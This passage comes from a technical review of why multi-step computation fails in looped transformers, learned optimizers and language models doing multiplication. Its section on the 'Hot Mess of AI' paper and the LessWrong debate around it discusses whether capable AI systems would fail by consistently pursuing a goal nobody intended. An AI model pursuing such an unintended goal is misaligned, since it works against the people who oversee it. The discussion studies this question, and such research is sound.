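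The main experiment tested hop 14 on inputs of length 20 (a starting entity and 19 relations). The model normally found the right entity at this hop in 93.8% of cases. When Liang and colleagues gave the fourteenth relation its consumed activations ahead of time, accuracy fell to 9.4%, as the model tended to skip this relation and use the next one. Adding the live-minus-consumed direction to those activations restored accuracy to 93.8%. Adding a random direction of the same size instead left it at 9.4%.

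Since the direction came from hops within the training range, the model must be using the same marker at hop 14, three hops past that range, which is good evidence that it learned a reusable step. The test used the same 64 chains that had supplied the direction, so it is better evidence of transfer to later positions than to new questions. Separately trained models provide some support. In polynomial iteration with M = 11, the same kind of intervention cut accuracy from 92.2% to 17.2%, and adding that model's own direction restored it to 90.6%.

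The marker moves along the input through attention between neighbouring relations. When Liang and colleagues cut this attention after position 11, average accuracy on the following hops fell from 84.0% to 0.6%, while accuracy on earlier hops was largely unchanged.

The decoupled loop model writes each intermediate entity at the position of the relation that produced it, moving forward one or two positions per pass. Replacing the activations at position 5 with those from a question with a different starting entity changed everything after that position. On 14-hop questions, the final answer then matched the one for the other starting entity in 73.4% of cases.

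The model soon becomes unable to use an entity written in this way for the next step. Its own output layer still decoded one early entity correctly in 96.9% of cases five passes after the entity appeared. But when Liang and colleagues copied these older activations to the front of the computation, the probability of the correct next entity peaked at 0.038, compared with 0.650 for fresh activations. Adding the average difference between fresh and old activations to the old ones raised that probability to 0.698.

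### Why both loops fail on longer chains

The table gives the share of correct final answers on the knowledge graph. For the decoupled loop, Liang and colleagues chose the number of passes that gave the best result at each length, so its figures are somewhat inflated.

| Relations in the chain | Matched loop | Decoupled loop |
|---|---|---|
| 11 (longest in training) | 100% | 96.9% |
| 19 | 70.3% | 40.6% |
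| 29 | 1.6% | 3.1% |

A constant error rate cannot explain these results. If the matched loop's 70.3% accuracy came from 19 independent steps, each step would be right 98.2% of the time, and 58% of the 29-step chains would succeed. In a separate sample, accuracy was 25% at 23 relations, so the horizon length is probably near 21, about twice the longest chain in training.

Liang and colleagues write the chance of an error-free run in a form that allows for this:

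S = (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − e_K)

Here e_k is the chance that step k goes wrong, given that all earlier steps were right. It may depend on k and the length of the input. If it is constant, the formula reduces to p^n.

Input length affects the matched loop's accuracy even after the same number of steps. On chains of 29 relations, its first error came on average at about the eighth step, well within the range it had trained on. On chains of 19, in the runs that went wrong, the first error came at about the thirteenth step.

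To find the cause, Liang and colleagues compared chains of 19 relations with the same chains extended to 29. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first 19 relations have identical activations in both versions, and the ten extra relations can affect only the equals sign, which comes last. At hops 12 to 19, the model found the right entity 84.0% of the time in the short version and 5.5% in the long one. Copying only the equals sign's activations from the short run into the long run, separately for each hop, raised accuracy in the long version to 83.6%. This shows that the relations were still usable in the long version and that the state at the equals sign had deteriorated.

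The position marker also fades at later positions. The difference between live and consumed relations, measured along the direction found in early hops, fell from 28.0 at relation 11 to 9.1 at relation 23. A simple classifier distinguished live relations from unread ones with about 99% accuracy at positions 13 to 18, but did no better than chance at positions 19 to 25.

In the decoupled loop, the entities become less distinct at later hops. The highest probability the model gave to the right entity averaged 0.982 at hop 5 and 0.713 at hop 16. Extra passes can make this worse by degrading entities that were already present. On chains of 19 relations, accuracy fell from 40.6% with 15 passes to 23.4% with 30.

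Errors persist in the knowledge-graph task because each relation is a permutation, so following the correct relation from a wrong entity always leads to another wrong entity. The network would have to repair the error itself, and neither design has a good way to do so. The matched loop overwrites its only copy of the current entity at every pass. The decoupled loop keeps earlier entities, but they are too old to restart from.

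In a fresh sample of 64 chains with 19 relations, 21 runs of the matched loop went wrong before the last step that could show a recovery. Two later returned to the right entity, but neither stayed correct, and only one of the 21 gave the right final answer. With 29 relations, all 64 runs went wrong. Of these, 22 later returned to the right entity, but none stayed correct, and guessing among 100 entities would account for about half of these returns.

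After the first error, the loop rarely continued from the wrong entity. The next output was the entity that would follow from the wrong one in none of the 21 shorter chains and only 2 of the 64 longer ones. In the longer chains, the top candidate at the first error had an average probability of only about 0.035, so the state no longer clearly represented any single entity. Rounding the state to the nearest entity at every pass might prevent this ambiguity from building up, as it did in the discrete graph networks, but Liang and colleagues did not test this.

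The matched loop already has recall and normalization after each pass, the two features Labovich recommends. These may keep a loop from drifting once it has an answer, but they don't guarantee that it can carry out 29 accurate steps to reach one.

### Right answers from the end of the chain

A model can answer a question about a long chain correctly without following the whole chain. Before Kohli and colleagues made every relation a permutation, their models appeared to generalize from 40 hops in training to 80. But when they replaced the activations from a 60-hop question, one at a time, with those from another question, only changes near the end of the list of relations had much effect. The last few relations were often enough to determine the answer, and the models had learned to use only those.

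Polynomial iteration shows how this can happen. Suppose M is 50 and two successive multipliers are both 10. A starting state s becomes 10s + 1, and then 10 × (10s + 1) + 1 = 100s + 11. Since 100s is a multiple of 50, the result is 11 whatever s was, so the earlier steps don't affect the answer. If the multipliers are drawn uniformly from the integers 0 to 49, the last 10 determine the answer in about 68% of cases and the last 20 in about 94%. A model that processes only the end of the chain can therefore do well on chains of any length.

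If M is prime and no multiplier is zero, every step is a permutation, so this shortcut is unavailable. Liang and colleagues' results largely fit this difference between composite and prime M. The matched loop generalized to longer chains for all five composite values of M but for only one of the three primes, 11. The decoupled loop succeeded for four of the composite values and none of the primes.

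With M = 50, the matched loop gave correct answers on longer chains, although its output layer showed little trace of the early intermediate states. The correct states became clear only near the end, whereas with M = 11 they were visible almost throughout. The missing trace does not prove that the model skipped those steps, because an intermediate state may still be present in a form that the output layer cannot read. Shortcuts also do not explain every success, since the matched loop also generalized in all six versions of the knowledge-graph task, where each relation is a permutation.

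An operation that merges several states into one can erase an earlier mistake, so even a model that follows every step instead of taking a shortcut has more chances to recover. High accuracy on tasks with such operations is therefore weaker evidence of precise execution than the same accuracy on permutations.

### Large looped language models

Developers have also built general-purpose language models as looped transformers, usually to get more computation from a given number of parameters. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters and 32 passes, and Ouro, with up to 2.6 billion parameters and four passes. The paper's own model, Loopie, has 20 billion parameters, uses 2 billion of them for each token, and makes only two passes.

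The main reason for so few passes is that training with N passes takes about N times the computation. A fair comparison for Huginn would therefore be an ordinary model with 112 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues found that the benefit of looping, compared with adding layers, was greatest at two passes and then fell quickly. Loopie also repeats each layer before going on to the next, instead of repeating the whole stack, so a pass is less like one step of an algorithm.

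Looping can still help with reasoning. Le and colleagues report that Saunshi and colleagues compared a 12-layer block applied twice with an ordinary 24-layer transformer trained on the same amount of text. The looped model scored 34.3 on mathematical word problems and the ordinary one 29.3, though the looped model was slightly worse at predicting text. However, the looped model was trained with both passes, and Le and colleagues warn that better results with more passes show extrapolation only if the number of passes exceeds the number used in training.

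By that standard, the evidence for large models is weak. Huginn was trained with a varying number of passes and receives the input again at each one, yet Labovich notes that its performance levels off beyond the number of passes seen in training. Small models show a similar limit, but the cause may be different. Researchers can trace where a small loop goes wrong when they know every correct intermediate state, but ordinary text doesn't provide those states. Kohli and colleagues cite one study of Huginn's activations that found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning inside the loop, and another that distinguished runs leading to right answers from runs leading to wrong ones.

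Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, offer a possible explanation for the levelling off. In many of the models they studied, each layer of the block converged to its own fixed point. The activations then repeated the same cycle on every pass, and the attention heads' behaviour stabilized. The small loops of Liang and colleagues made progress only while their attention kept moving to new relations. If a language model's loop has settled into a fixed cycle, further passes will preserve its answer but are unlikely to carry out new steps.

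## Imitating an optimizer step by step

In the looped transformers, a run that reached a wrong entity rarely recovered. An optimizer, by contrast, corrects part of the error from a bad step. It searches for the lowest point of a surface by taking many small steps downhill, and it computes each one from its current position, so the next step still leads downhill even though it starts from the wrong place.

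The simplest optimizer is gradient descent. At each step it computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the surface rises fastest, and moves the opposite way:

x(t+1) = x(t) − η × gradient at x(t)

The learning rate η controls how far each step moves the position x, which is the optimizer's state. Because x is a list of numbers, an error in it has a size and a direction, unlike in tasks where a state is simply right or wrong.

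Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, trained small transformers to imitate an optimizer. They wanted to know whether AI systems, as they become more capable, will fail by consistently pursuing a goal nobody intended or by being a "hot mess" whose actions don't serve any goal. Imitating an optimizer is a toy version of this problem in which the right goal, the lowest point, is known exactly.

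### Down a narrow valley

The surface was a quadratic function of four variables:

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

The surface's minimum is at b, and the randomly generated matrix A determines how quickly the surface rises in each direction. Hägele and colleagues set the condition number to 50, so the surface curves 50 times as strongly in its steepest direction as in its flattest. It resembles a long, narrow valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor.

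In such a valley, the correct direction is hard to determine from the position. Suppose the optimizer is 1 unit from the minimum along the valley floor. An offset of 0.02 towards one of the steepest sides then contributes as much to the gradient as that 1 unit does, and turns the correct step by 45 degrees. A random matrix also rotates the valley relative to the coordinate axes, so the network has to combine small differences in all four coordinates.

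The optimizer that supplied the training data moved downhill by 0.005 at every step. Hägele and colleagues ran it from 20,000 random starting points for 4,096 steps each, which produced about 80 million pairs of a position and the correct next update. They kept a tenth of the runs for validation.

The transformers read and wrote each of these numbers as a sign, an exponent and five digits, with one token for each. For example, −0.0032 is −3.2000 × 10⁻³, which takes seven tokens: the minus sign, 3 for the exponent, and 3, 2, 0, 0, 0. If the network gets the last digit wrong by one, the update changes by 0.0000001. If it writes 4 for the exponent, the update shrinks to a tenth, and a wrong sign reverses it. The training loss scores every token's prediction in the same way, although some tokens affect the run's final result far more than others.

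Hägele and colleagues trained models of 47,000 to 5 million parameters with teacher forcing, then ran each model for 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points. At each step, the model produced an update, ordinary software added it to the position, and the new position became the next input. The model never saw its earlier positions or updates, which ruled out self-conditioning. An earlier mistake could affect later steps only by changing the position the model received.

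The rollouts were also only half as long as the training runs, and the number of earlier steps cannot be inferred from a position. The experiment therefore tests execution rather than length generalization.

A rollout contains 57,344 written tokens, at 28 per step. A 50% chance of getting them all right would require an error rate of about one in 83,000 tokens. But they don't all have to be right, because later optimizer steps partly undo a small error.

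### Bias fell faster than variance

The training loss fell as a power law with model size. In the rollouts, larger models followed the optimizer's path for longer and reached lower points on the surface. Smaller models followed it up to a tipping point and then stagnated.

Hägele and colleagues split the remaining error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

The paper measures bias as the distance from the average outcome to the right one, and variance as the scatter around that average. On a multiple-choice question, a model that always picks the same wrong answer has bias but no variance, while one that switches between answers has variance. The paper's main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of error due to variance.

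In the optimizer experiment, variance's share of the error rose with the number of steps for every model. Larger models reduced bias much faster than variance, so more of their remaining error was variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learn the correct objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

Large language models showed a related pattern. On science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, the share of error due to variance rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Model size had a less consistent effect. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had a lower variance share on easy questions and a somewhat higher one on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

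Averaging several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues note that this is impractical when actions change the world, since the system usually can't return to the earlier state and try again.

### What the variance measures

Averaging repeated attempts would not have helped the small optimizers. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so a model takes the same path every time it starts from the same point. The variance in this experiment can therefore come only from the different starting points, whereas for the language models it measures how much repeated answers to the same question differ.

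Some of the spread between starting points is not caused by errors. Suppose two runs move without error along a line whose minimum is at 0, one starting at 2 and the other at 3. Their average position is 2.5, so bias² is 6.25 and the variance is 0.25, which is 3.8% of the total. After 400 perfect steps of 0.005, the runs are at 0 and 1. Bias² has fallen to 0.25 while the variance is still 0.25, so the variance is now 50% of the total.

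This example applies if the starting points lay mostly to one side of the minimum, or if Hägele and colleagues averaged distances from the minimum instead of positions. The appendix's one-sentence description of the calculation fits either method. If they had averaged the positions of starting points spread evenly around the minimum, the error would have been all variance from the beginning, so variance's share could not have risen.

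A perfect imitator would not settle exactly at the minimum either. Once it is closer than 0.005, a step of fixed length overshoots, and the run keeps moving back and forth. In the steepest direction, it eventually alternates between points 0.0025 on either side of the minimum. If runs from different starting points stop on different sides, their positions average out near the minimum, so nearly all the remaining error is variance, even with perfect imitation.

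Larger models came closer to the optimizer's path, so part of their higher variance share may reflect better imitation. Comparing each model's bias and variance with the optimizer's, from the same starting points, would separate this effect from execution errors.

It is also unclear whether the models learned a general method. The input gives a position but doesn't describe the surface, so each model could learn only one surface. It may have learned to compute the gradient, or only which direction to move from each region. Only a test on new surfaces, described in the input, could distinguish the two.

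### How a valley magnifies small errors

The calculation here uses ordinary gradient descent because it is easier to analyse than steps of a fixed length, so it is an illustration, not a model of the experiment. The learning rate is set so that one step removes the whole distance to the minimum in the steepest direction. With a condition number of 50, the same step removes only a fiftieth of the distance in the flattest direction, so 0.98 of it remains.

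An error in the steepest direction is gone after one step. In the flattest direction, 82% of it is left after ten steps and 13% after 100. If every step adds the same small error s, the run comes to rest at a distance of

s / (1 − 0.98) = 50 s

from the minimum. For independent random errors with a standard deviation of r, the variance levels off at

r² / (1 − 0.98²) ≈ 25 r²

The typical distance is then only about five times r. Bias² grows to 2,500 s², which is about 100 times the variance when the constant and random errors are equally large.

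| Model | Constant error s | Random error r | Bias² | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.000025 | 1% |
| Larger, with both errors cut to a tenth | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.000025 | 0.00000025 | 1% |
| Larger, with the constant error cut further | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.00000025 | 0.00000025 | 50% |

The valley magnifies bias more than variance for every model, so if a larger model made the same kinds of errors, only one-tenth as large, the variance share would stay the same. For the share to rise, the constant error has to shrink faster than the random error. A rise would therefore support Hägele and colleagues' reading, unless it comes from small models stalling and from spread that occurs even without errors.

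A greedy model's update depends only on the position it reads, so its errors are not truly random. They can still look random when they vary irregularly from one position to the next. But runs that enter the valley from the same end pass through similar positions, so they probably make similar errors there, which count as bias.

The constant error also has a more surprising property. In the flattest direction, with the minimum at 0, each step computes

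x(t+1) = 0.98 × x(t) + s

A flawless optimizer would compute the same path on a valley whose minimum is at 50 s. Nobody could tell from the path alone whether the network is optimizing the right objective with slight errors or a shifted objective perfectly.

Far from the minimum, an optimizer with a fixed step length moves 0.005 per step along the valley floor however far it still has to go, so a run that has fallen 0.1 behind stays 0.1 behind. In the error model from the beginning, L is about 1 along the valley until the run gets close to the minimum, while errors towards the steep sides still shrink. Falling 0.1 behind adds only 20 steps, which matters little in a rollout that can cover more than 10 units. A persistent error in direction matters more, because it can stop the run before it reaches the minimum.

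### Does inability count as a wrong goal?

On LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, the user RobertM criticized the paper in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objecting that the small optimizers' bias came from a lack of ability. A small model that stalls in the valley isn't optimizing for some other point, so its improvement with size is almost no evidence about whether a very capable system would pursue a goal of its own.

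RobertM also objected to judging a system by its variance share. By that measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost entirely "incoherent", though it might be competent enough to do harm. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. Similarly, in the table above, the model in the last row has a much higher variance share than the one in the first, but its total error is 5,000 times smaller.

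One commenter defended the optimizer experiment, arguing that bias fell faster than variance and that this is at least some evidence that models learn the right target before they become good general optimizers. The strength of that evidence remained unresolved.

One of the paper's authors conceded in the comments that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. That term does not cover how few errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single transcript are related. The relationship between errors within a transcript matters most for compounding, because one mistake can cause the next, but comparing final outcomes does not reveal it.

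Sohl-Dickstein, another co-author, defended the main argument in more detail. He questioned the distinction between ability and propensity, since a lack of ability can produce a tendency to behave a certain way. He called RobertM's hypothetical model "a much better position to be in", because any goal it pursued without having been trained to would vary across copies and over time. A system trained towards a bad goal would still be dangerous. He accepted that the broken model is coherent by this definition, but stressed that the paper is about what kind of errors a model makes, not how many.

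Sohl-Dickstein also argued that trends measured in small systems often extrapolate to large ones, and said he trusts them more than thought experiments. Extrapolating is reasonable for a quantity that researchers have followed across many sizes and tasks, but the optimizer experiment covers only one optimizer, a four-dimensional surface and about a hundredfold range of sizes. His argument about copies doesn't fit the experiment well either, because two copies of a greedy model that start from the same point take the same path.

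RobertM's objection seems right for the small models. A constant execution error and a shifted goal can produce identical paths, so measuring bias alone isn't enough to distinguish them. Bias is still useful for predicting where a run will end, because identical paths end in the same place, whatever their cause.

Hägele and colleagues later replaced "incoherence" with "error-incoherence" in the paper. They also revised their blog post, where they now describe the relationship between model intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent but still present the result on longer reasoning as their most robust finding.

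### Gradient descent on problems in the prompt

Other researchers have trained transformers to optimize a new surface for every input. The usual task is linear regression. The prompt contains pairs of inputs and outputs that follow a hidden rule, y = w × x, and the model has to find w. One step of gradient descent on n examples is

w ← w − (η/n) × Σ (w × xᵢ − yᵢ) × xᵢ

Suppose the examples are (1, 3) and (2, 6), so w should be 3. Starting from 0 with a learning rate of 0.2, the estimates are 1.5, 2.25, 2.625 and so on, and each step halves the distance to 3. If the network outputs 1.7 instead of 1.5, the next two estimates are 2.35 and 2.675. The error relative to the correct estimates shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1 to 0.05.

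The sum over examples suits attention, which adds up contributions from many tokens. An attention layer without softmax can compute the update exactly. Cai and Cao (2026) summarize the earlier research in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*. In 2022 and 2023, Akyürek, von Oswald and their colleagues showed in experiments that transformers can use gradient descent to solve linear regression problems given in the prompt. In 2024, Gatmiry and colleagues showed that a looped transformer can implement the method. In 2025, Huang and colleagues showed that a transformer can learn to write one update per step of its chain of thought when trained on steps produced by gradient descent.

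These models have learned more of the procedure than a network that has learned only a single valley, because the regression surface changes with the examples in the prompt. But these surfaces still belong to a narrow family. With many random examples, the surface becomes almost equally steep in every direction, so it lacks the slow, flat direction that made Hägele and colleagues' task difficult.

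Li and colleagues analysed what happens to errors in such a model. They use the Jacobian, a table that lists how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. Its spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a small error. This is the many-dimensional version of L in the simple error model. For gradient descent on linear regression, the Jacobian of one step is approximately

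I − η S

where I leaves a list of numbers unchanged and S is a matrix computed from the examples. In the one-dimensional case above, S is 2.5, so the factor is 1 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5. As long as the spectral norm is below 1, the step is a contraction.

Li and colleagues prove that training leads a simplified transformer to such a solution. In their experiments with ten unknown weights, the loss came close to zero even when they added small random errors. Runs with more steps had lower losses because each step removed more old error than it added.

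The result extends to a transformer with three attention heads on problems where the output is the square of w × x. The proof for this case requires a starting point at least three-quarters of the way to the answer. On a loss surface with several valleys, a step can be a contraction near the right solution but not everywhere, so a large enough error could still lead the run elsewhere.

### When every step rereads the history

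Most language models read their whole earlier output at each step, not just the latest state. An early error can then reach the final answer directly, or by first changing one or more steps in between. Li and colleagues derive a bound that includes all of these routes. For an error at step i, they define an amplification factor at a later step t:

ρ(i,t) = ‖J(i,t)‖ + Σ ‖J(k,t)‖ × ρ(i,k)

Here ‖J(i,t)‖ measures how strongly step t can respond directly to a change in step i, and k runs over the steps between them. The extra loss in a rollout of T steps, compared with the loss when all earlier steps are correct, is then at most

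C × Σ ρ(t,T) × ε(t) + a term for larger errors

where ε(t) is the largest error that step t makes when it starts from correct steps, and C depends on how the loss is measured.

If every step depends only on the one before it, with a factor of L, then ρ is L raised to the number of steps between the error and the end. This is the bound that Yuan and colleagues use. With access to the full history, errors can grow even when every single dependence is weak. Suppose each step responds to every earlier step with a factor of 0.1. After m further steps, the amplification factor is

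0.1 × 1.1^(m−1)

The bound on the error is 0.1 after one step but about 10.7 after 50. In a network that sees only the latest state, with the same factor of 0.1, the error would have almost vanished by then. The bound assumes that the error's effects through all routes add up in the same direction, so actual errors can stay much smaller. It still shows why removing the history helped graph networks, which needed only the current state.

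The bound is better for comparing training methods than for predicting errors. For the language model Qwen-1.5B, after fine-tuning on graph algorithms, it was about eight times the actual extra loss. For Llama-1B and Gemma-2B, it was between 100,000 and a million times too large. These measurements covered at most six steps, too few to reliably distinguish exponential growth from other rapid growth.

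Li and colleagues used the bound to design a two-part training method. The model trains on only some of the algorithm's intermediate steps, so errors can pass through fewer steps. It also trains with its weights rounded to a few possible values, which makes its output less sensitive to small changes in the input. Unlike discretization, this rounding applies to the weights, so it does not remove errors from the state between steps.

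Both changes made individual steps less accurate, but they reduced error amplification by more. On Bellman-Ford, accuracy rose to 80.3%, from 75.3% with ordinary fine-tuning on written steps. On inputs 10% longer than those in training, it rose from 47.2% to 50.1%. On inputs 20% longer, every method scored below 25% on the graph tasks, so making the model less sensitive to its own errors evidently does not give it a procedure that works at new lengths.

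### Learning a faster optimizer

A longer history can also help an optimizer. Gradient descent is slow along a valley floor because the slope there is so gentle. The heavy-ball method speeds it up by keeping part of the previous movement:

w(t+1) = w(t) − α × gradient + β × (w(t) − w(t−1))

The state now consists of the last two positions. With a condition number of 50 and the standard choice of α and β, the remaining distance is eventually multiplied by about 0.75 at each step, compared with 0.98 for the gradient descent in the illustration.

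The faster heavy-ball method also changes how errors build up. In the flattest direction, it magnifies a constant error about 16 times, compared with 50 for gradient descent, and the variance of a random error about 19 times, compared with 25. But in the steepest direction it also magnifies that variance about 19 times, while the gradient descent above removes each old error in a single step. An imitator whose errors are mostly constant would therefore gain more from the heavy-ball method than one whose errors are mostly random.

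Cai and Cao found that a transformer can discover this method without seeing it. They trained a one-layer model with simplified attention on linear regression in two stages. In the first, gradient descent supplied the correct steps. In the second, the model ran on its own outputs and was rewarded for being close to the true weights at every step, so it could take a different path from gradient descent.

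After the second stage, the model closely matched a well-tuned heavy-ball method in which α and β can change from step to step. Cai and Cao tested it with 12 and 16 unknown weights and up to 24 steps. They also proved that, in a version with special starting weights and one frozen block of weights, the model's outputs in the second half of the run approximate the heavy-ball method with a one-step delay.

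The first stage, imitating gradient descent, was essential. When Cai and Cao trained a model with random starting weights directly on its own rollouts, the training gradients grew too large for the computer to represent. Lower learning rates only delayed the failure. An untrained step may enlarge its input, and repeating the step compounds the growth. Imitation first gives the model a step that already shrinks errors, which further training can improve.

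The model also needed a distinct position signal for each step. Without these signals, the same two-stage training produced something close to ordinary gradient descent, presumably because the model could not pick out its latest outputs or change its coefficients from step to step. But using them meant that Cai and Cao had to fix the maximum number of steps before training. A model built for 24 steps has no signal for the 25th, even if its errors are still shrinking.

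### How precise a learned optimizer can be

The number format also limits how close a learned optimizer can get to the minimum. In Hägele and colleagues' encoding, a coordinate between 1 and 10 has four digits after the decimal point, so rounding may shift it by up to 0.00005. In the steepest direction, a shift of that size changes the gradient as much as moving 0.0025 along the flattest one. Even a network that had learned the gradient perfectly could therefore step in a noticeably wrong direction near the minimum.

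More digits would help this optimizer little, because its steps of 0.005 already keep it moving around the minimum at a scale similar to the rounding error. Ordinary gradient descent takes smaller steps as the slope flattens, so it can benefit from the extra precision. Cai and Cao trained their models with 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits, so rounding constrained those models far less than it constrains a network that reads five digits per coordinate.

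## Multiplication and other repetitive tasks in language models

Large language models are trained on many descriptions of long multiplication and can explain the method, but they multiply less accurately as the numbers get longer. Researchers disagree about why. Some think the models never learned the method and assemble their answers from calculations in their training data. Others think the models follow the method, but small errors in their attention add up until a step goes wrong.

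### Faith and Fate

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, made the best-known case for pieced-together answers. They tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, so their scores are now history. One task was multiplication and another was a logic puzzle about who lives in which house. The third came from dynamic programming, which solves a problem by building on the answers to smaller ones. The model receives a list of whole numbers and has to pick the ones with the largest sum, without picking two neighbours. From 3, 2, 1, 5, 2 it should pick 3 and 5. An algorithm can work backwards through the list, computing the best sum available from each position onwards:

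best(i) = max(best(i+1), a(i) + best(i+2), 0)

Here a(i) is the number at position i, and the best sums, from the last position to the first, are 2, 5, 5, 7 and 8.

Dziri and colleagues represented each problem as a computation graph whose nodes are values, with arrows to each value from those that produced it. In 7 × 49, for example, 7 × 9 = 63 gives a 3 to write and a 6 to carry, and 7 × 4 + 6 = 34 completes the answer, 343. The graph's depth is its longest chain of arrows. The number of nodes divided by the depth roughly measures how many values the model must handle in parallel, and accuracy fell as this number rose. Without special training, GPT-4 got 59% of 3-digit by 3-digit multiplications right and ChatGPT got 55%. Both scored close to zero on the largest problems.

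Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications to rule out too little training as the cause of its errors. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but did badly on larger ones. When they also trained it on written-out steps, it still failed completely on sizes beyond those in its training. They continued training long after accuracy had levelled off, in two runs that cost $90,000 in total, but this did not help. In the dynamic-programming task, a model trained on lists of up to five numbers failed in the same way on lists of six to ten.

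This is a failure of length generalization. Small transformers failed at addition in a similar way until researchers changed the format and the position signals. The result therefore shows what GPT-3 learned from these examples, but not what a transformer can learn.

Dziri and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error in a model's written working. Suppose a model computes 7 × 49 and carries 5 instead of 6. This is a local error, because the model had the right inputs but processed them wrongly. If it then writes 28 + 5 = 33, it makes a propagation error, because the arithmetic is correct but the wrong carry makes the value wrong. If it instead writes 28 + 5 = 34, it makes a restoration error, because the value is right but doesn't follow from the previous line.

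Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones, and the share of fully correct values fell towards zero deeper in the graph. Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models can do single steps but can't combine them. But a model that follows the correct method and makes one early mistake would produce the same pattern of errors, since every value that depends on that mistake would also be wrong.

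Restoration errors, in which the model reaches a correct result despite earlier mistakes, are better evidence. They were common in the dynamic-programming task and the puzzles. In 4-digit by 2-digit multiplication, a size absent from training, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one error in the working, so the model can't have got those answers by carrying out the steps it wrote down.

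Dziri and colleagues also counted how often the calculations inside each test problem had appeared in the training data. Calculations from correctly solved problems had appeared more often, as one would expect if the model matches familiar fragments. But problems with few carries might be both easier and more alike, and comparing frequencies can't separate the effect of familiarity from that of ease. The models also got the first and last digits of a product right far more often than the whole product. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the two factors, and knowing the first digits of both factors removes 79% of the uncertainty about the first digit of the product, so a model can learn to predict these digits without working through the whole multiplication.

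### What the two propositions assume

*Faith and Fate* contains a second argument, which concerns execution. Its first proposition covers an answer that combines n separate applications of the same function, such as the n rows of a long multiplication. Let e be the chance that one application goes wrong, and d an upper limit on the chance that wrong parts still combine into the right answer. If the errors are independent and the model combines the parts perfectly, then

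P(wrong) > (1 − d) × (1 − (1 − e)^n)

With d close to zero, this is the p^n argument again. The second proposition covers n applications in a row, each starting from the previous result. If a wrong value leads back to a right one with a probability of at most c, then

P(right) ≤ c/(c + e) + (1 − e − c)^(n−1) × (1 − e − c/(c + e))

As n grows, the chance of failure approaches at least e/(e + c), which is also the long-run share of wrong states in the simple recovery model. Dziri and colleagues argue that c is much smaller than e, because a wrong input rarely produces the right output by luck. If so, failure becomes almost certain for large n.

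The algebra is correct, but it applies to any system that errs at a fixed rate and doesn't check its work, not just transformers. If the error rate e is one in a million, failure is still certain eventually, but its probability reaches 50% only after about 693,000 steps. A model that rereads and corrects its work also has a much higher chance c of recovering from an error than it would by luck.

The propositions also don't fit well with the rest of the paper. They describe a model that has learned the step and sometimes gets it wrong, but a model that matches fragments has no reliable step to repeat.

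### Attention errors that reach a threshold

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, keep the idea of slips but drop the assumption that they are independent. Their model covers tasks that repeat a simple step and need only a few tokens at each one. It makes four assumptions:

1. On a given task and prompt, the language model behaves like a small transformer whose weights differ slightly from those of one that never errs.
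2. Just before it picks a token, its activations differ from the perfect ones by an error vector, and it picks a wrong token if this vector is longer than a threshold τ.
3. The longest error vector in a run has q components, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance v.
4. This variance grows with the square of the task's length c, so v = σ²c².

(From here on, c is a length and no longer a recovery rate.)

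The fourth assumption relies on the softmax leak, meaning that softmax gives every irrelevant token a little attention weight. If each of c tokens contributes a similar small error in the same direction, the total error is proportional to c and its variance to c². If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the variance would be proportional to c. In either case, the growth is limited because attention weights add up to 1.

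A run succeeds if the squared components of its longest error vector add up to less than τ². The sum of q squared normal variables follows a chi-squared distribution, apart from a scale factor, so

accuracy = γ(q/2, τ²/(2v)) / Γ(q/2)

The lower incomplete gamma function γ(s, y) is the integral of t^(s−1) × e^(−t) from 0 to y, and Γ(s) is the same integral up to infinity. Setting r = qσ²/τ² turns this into the paper's main formula:

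accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Raju and Netrapalli measure c by the length of the input or output, such as the number of digits. They interpret q as the number of directions in which the output can go wrong, or roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. The average squared magnitude of the error vector is qσ²c², and rc² is that average divided by the squared threshold. The parameter r therefore measures the noise at c = 1, and errors typically reach the threshold when c is about 1/√r.

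For q = 2 the formula becomes

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

The table uses r = 0.0001, which puts the typical breaking point near c = 100. The last column has a constant error rate of 0.46% per token, chosen to give the same accuracy at that length.

| Length c | Attention errors with a threshold | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100.0% | 91.2% |
| 50 | 98.2% | 79.5% |
| 100 | 63.2% | 63.2% |
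| 200 | 22.1% | 40.0% |
| 400 | 6.1% | 16.0% |

Choosing a token discretizes the model's output, and at short lengths this thresholding removes nearly every error. Accuracy can therefore stay almost perfect at first as length increases, and then drop.

At very long lengths the order reverses again. When y is small, γ(s, y) is approximately y^s/s, so for large c

accuracy ≈ (q/(2rc²))^(q/2) / Γ(q/2 + 1)

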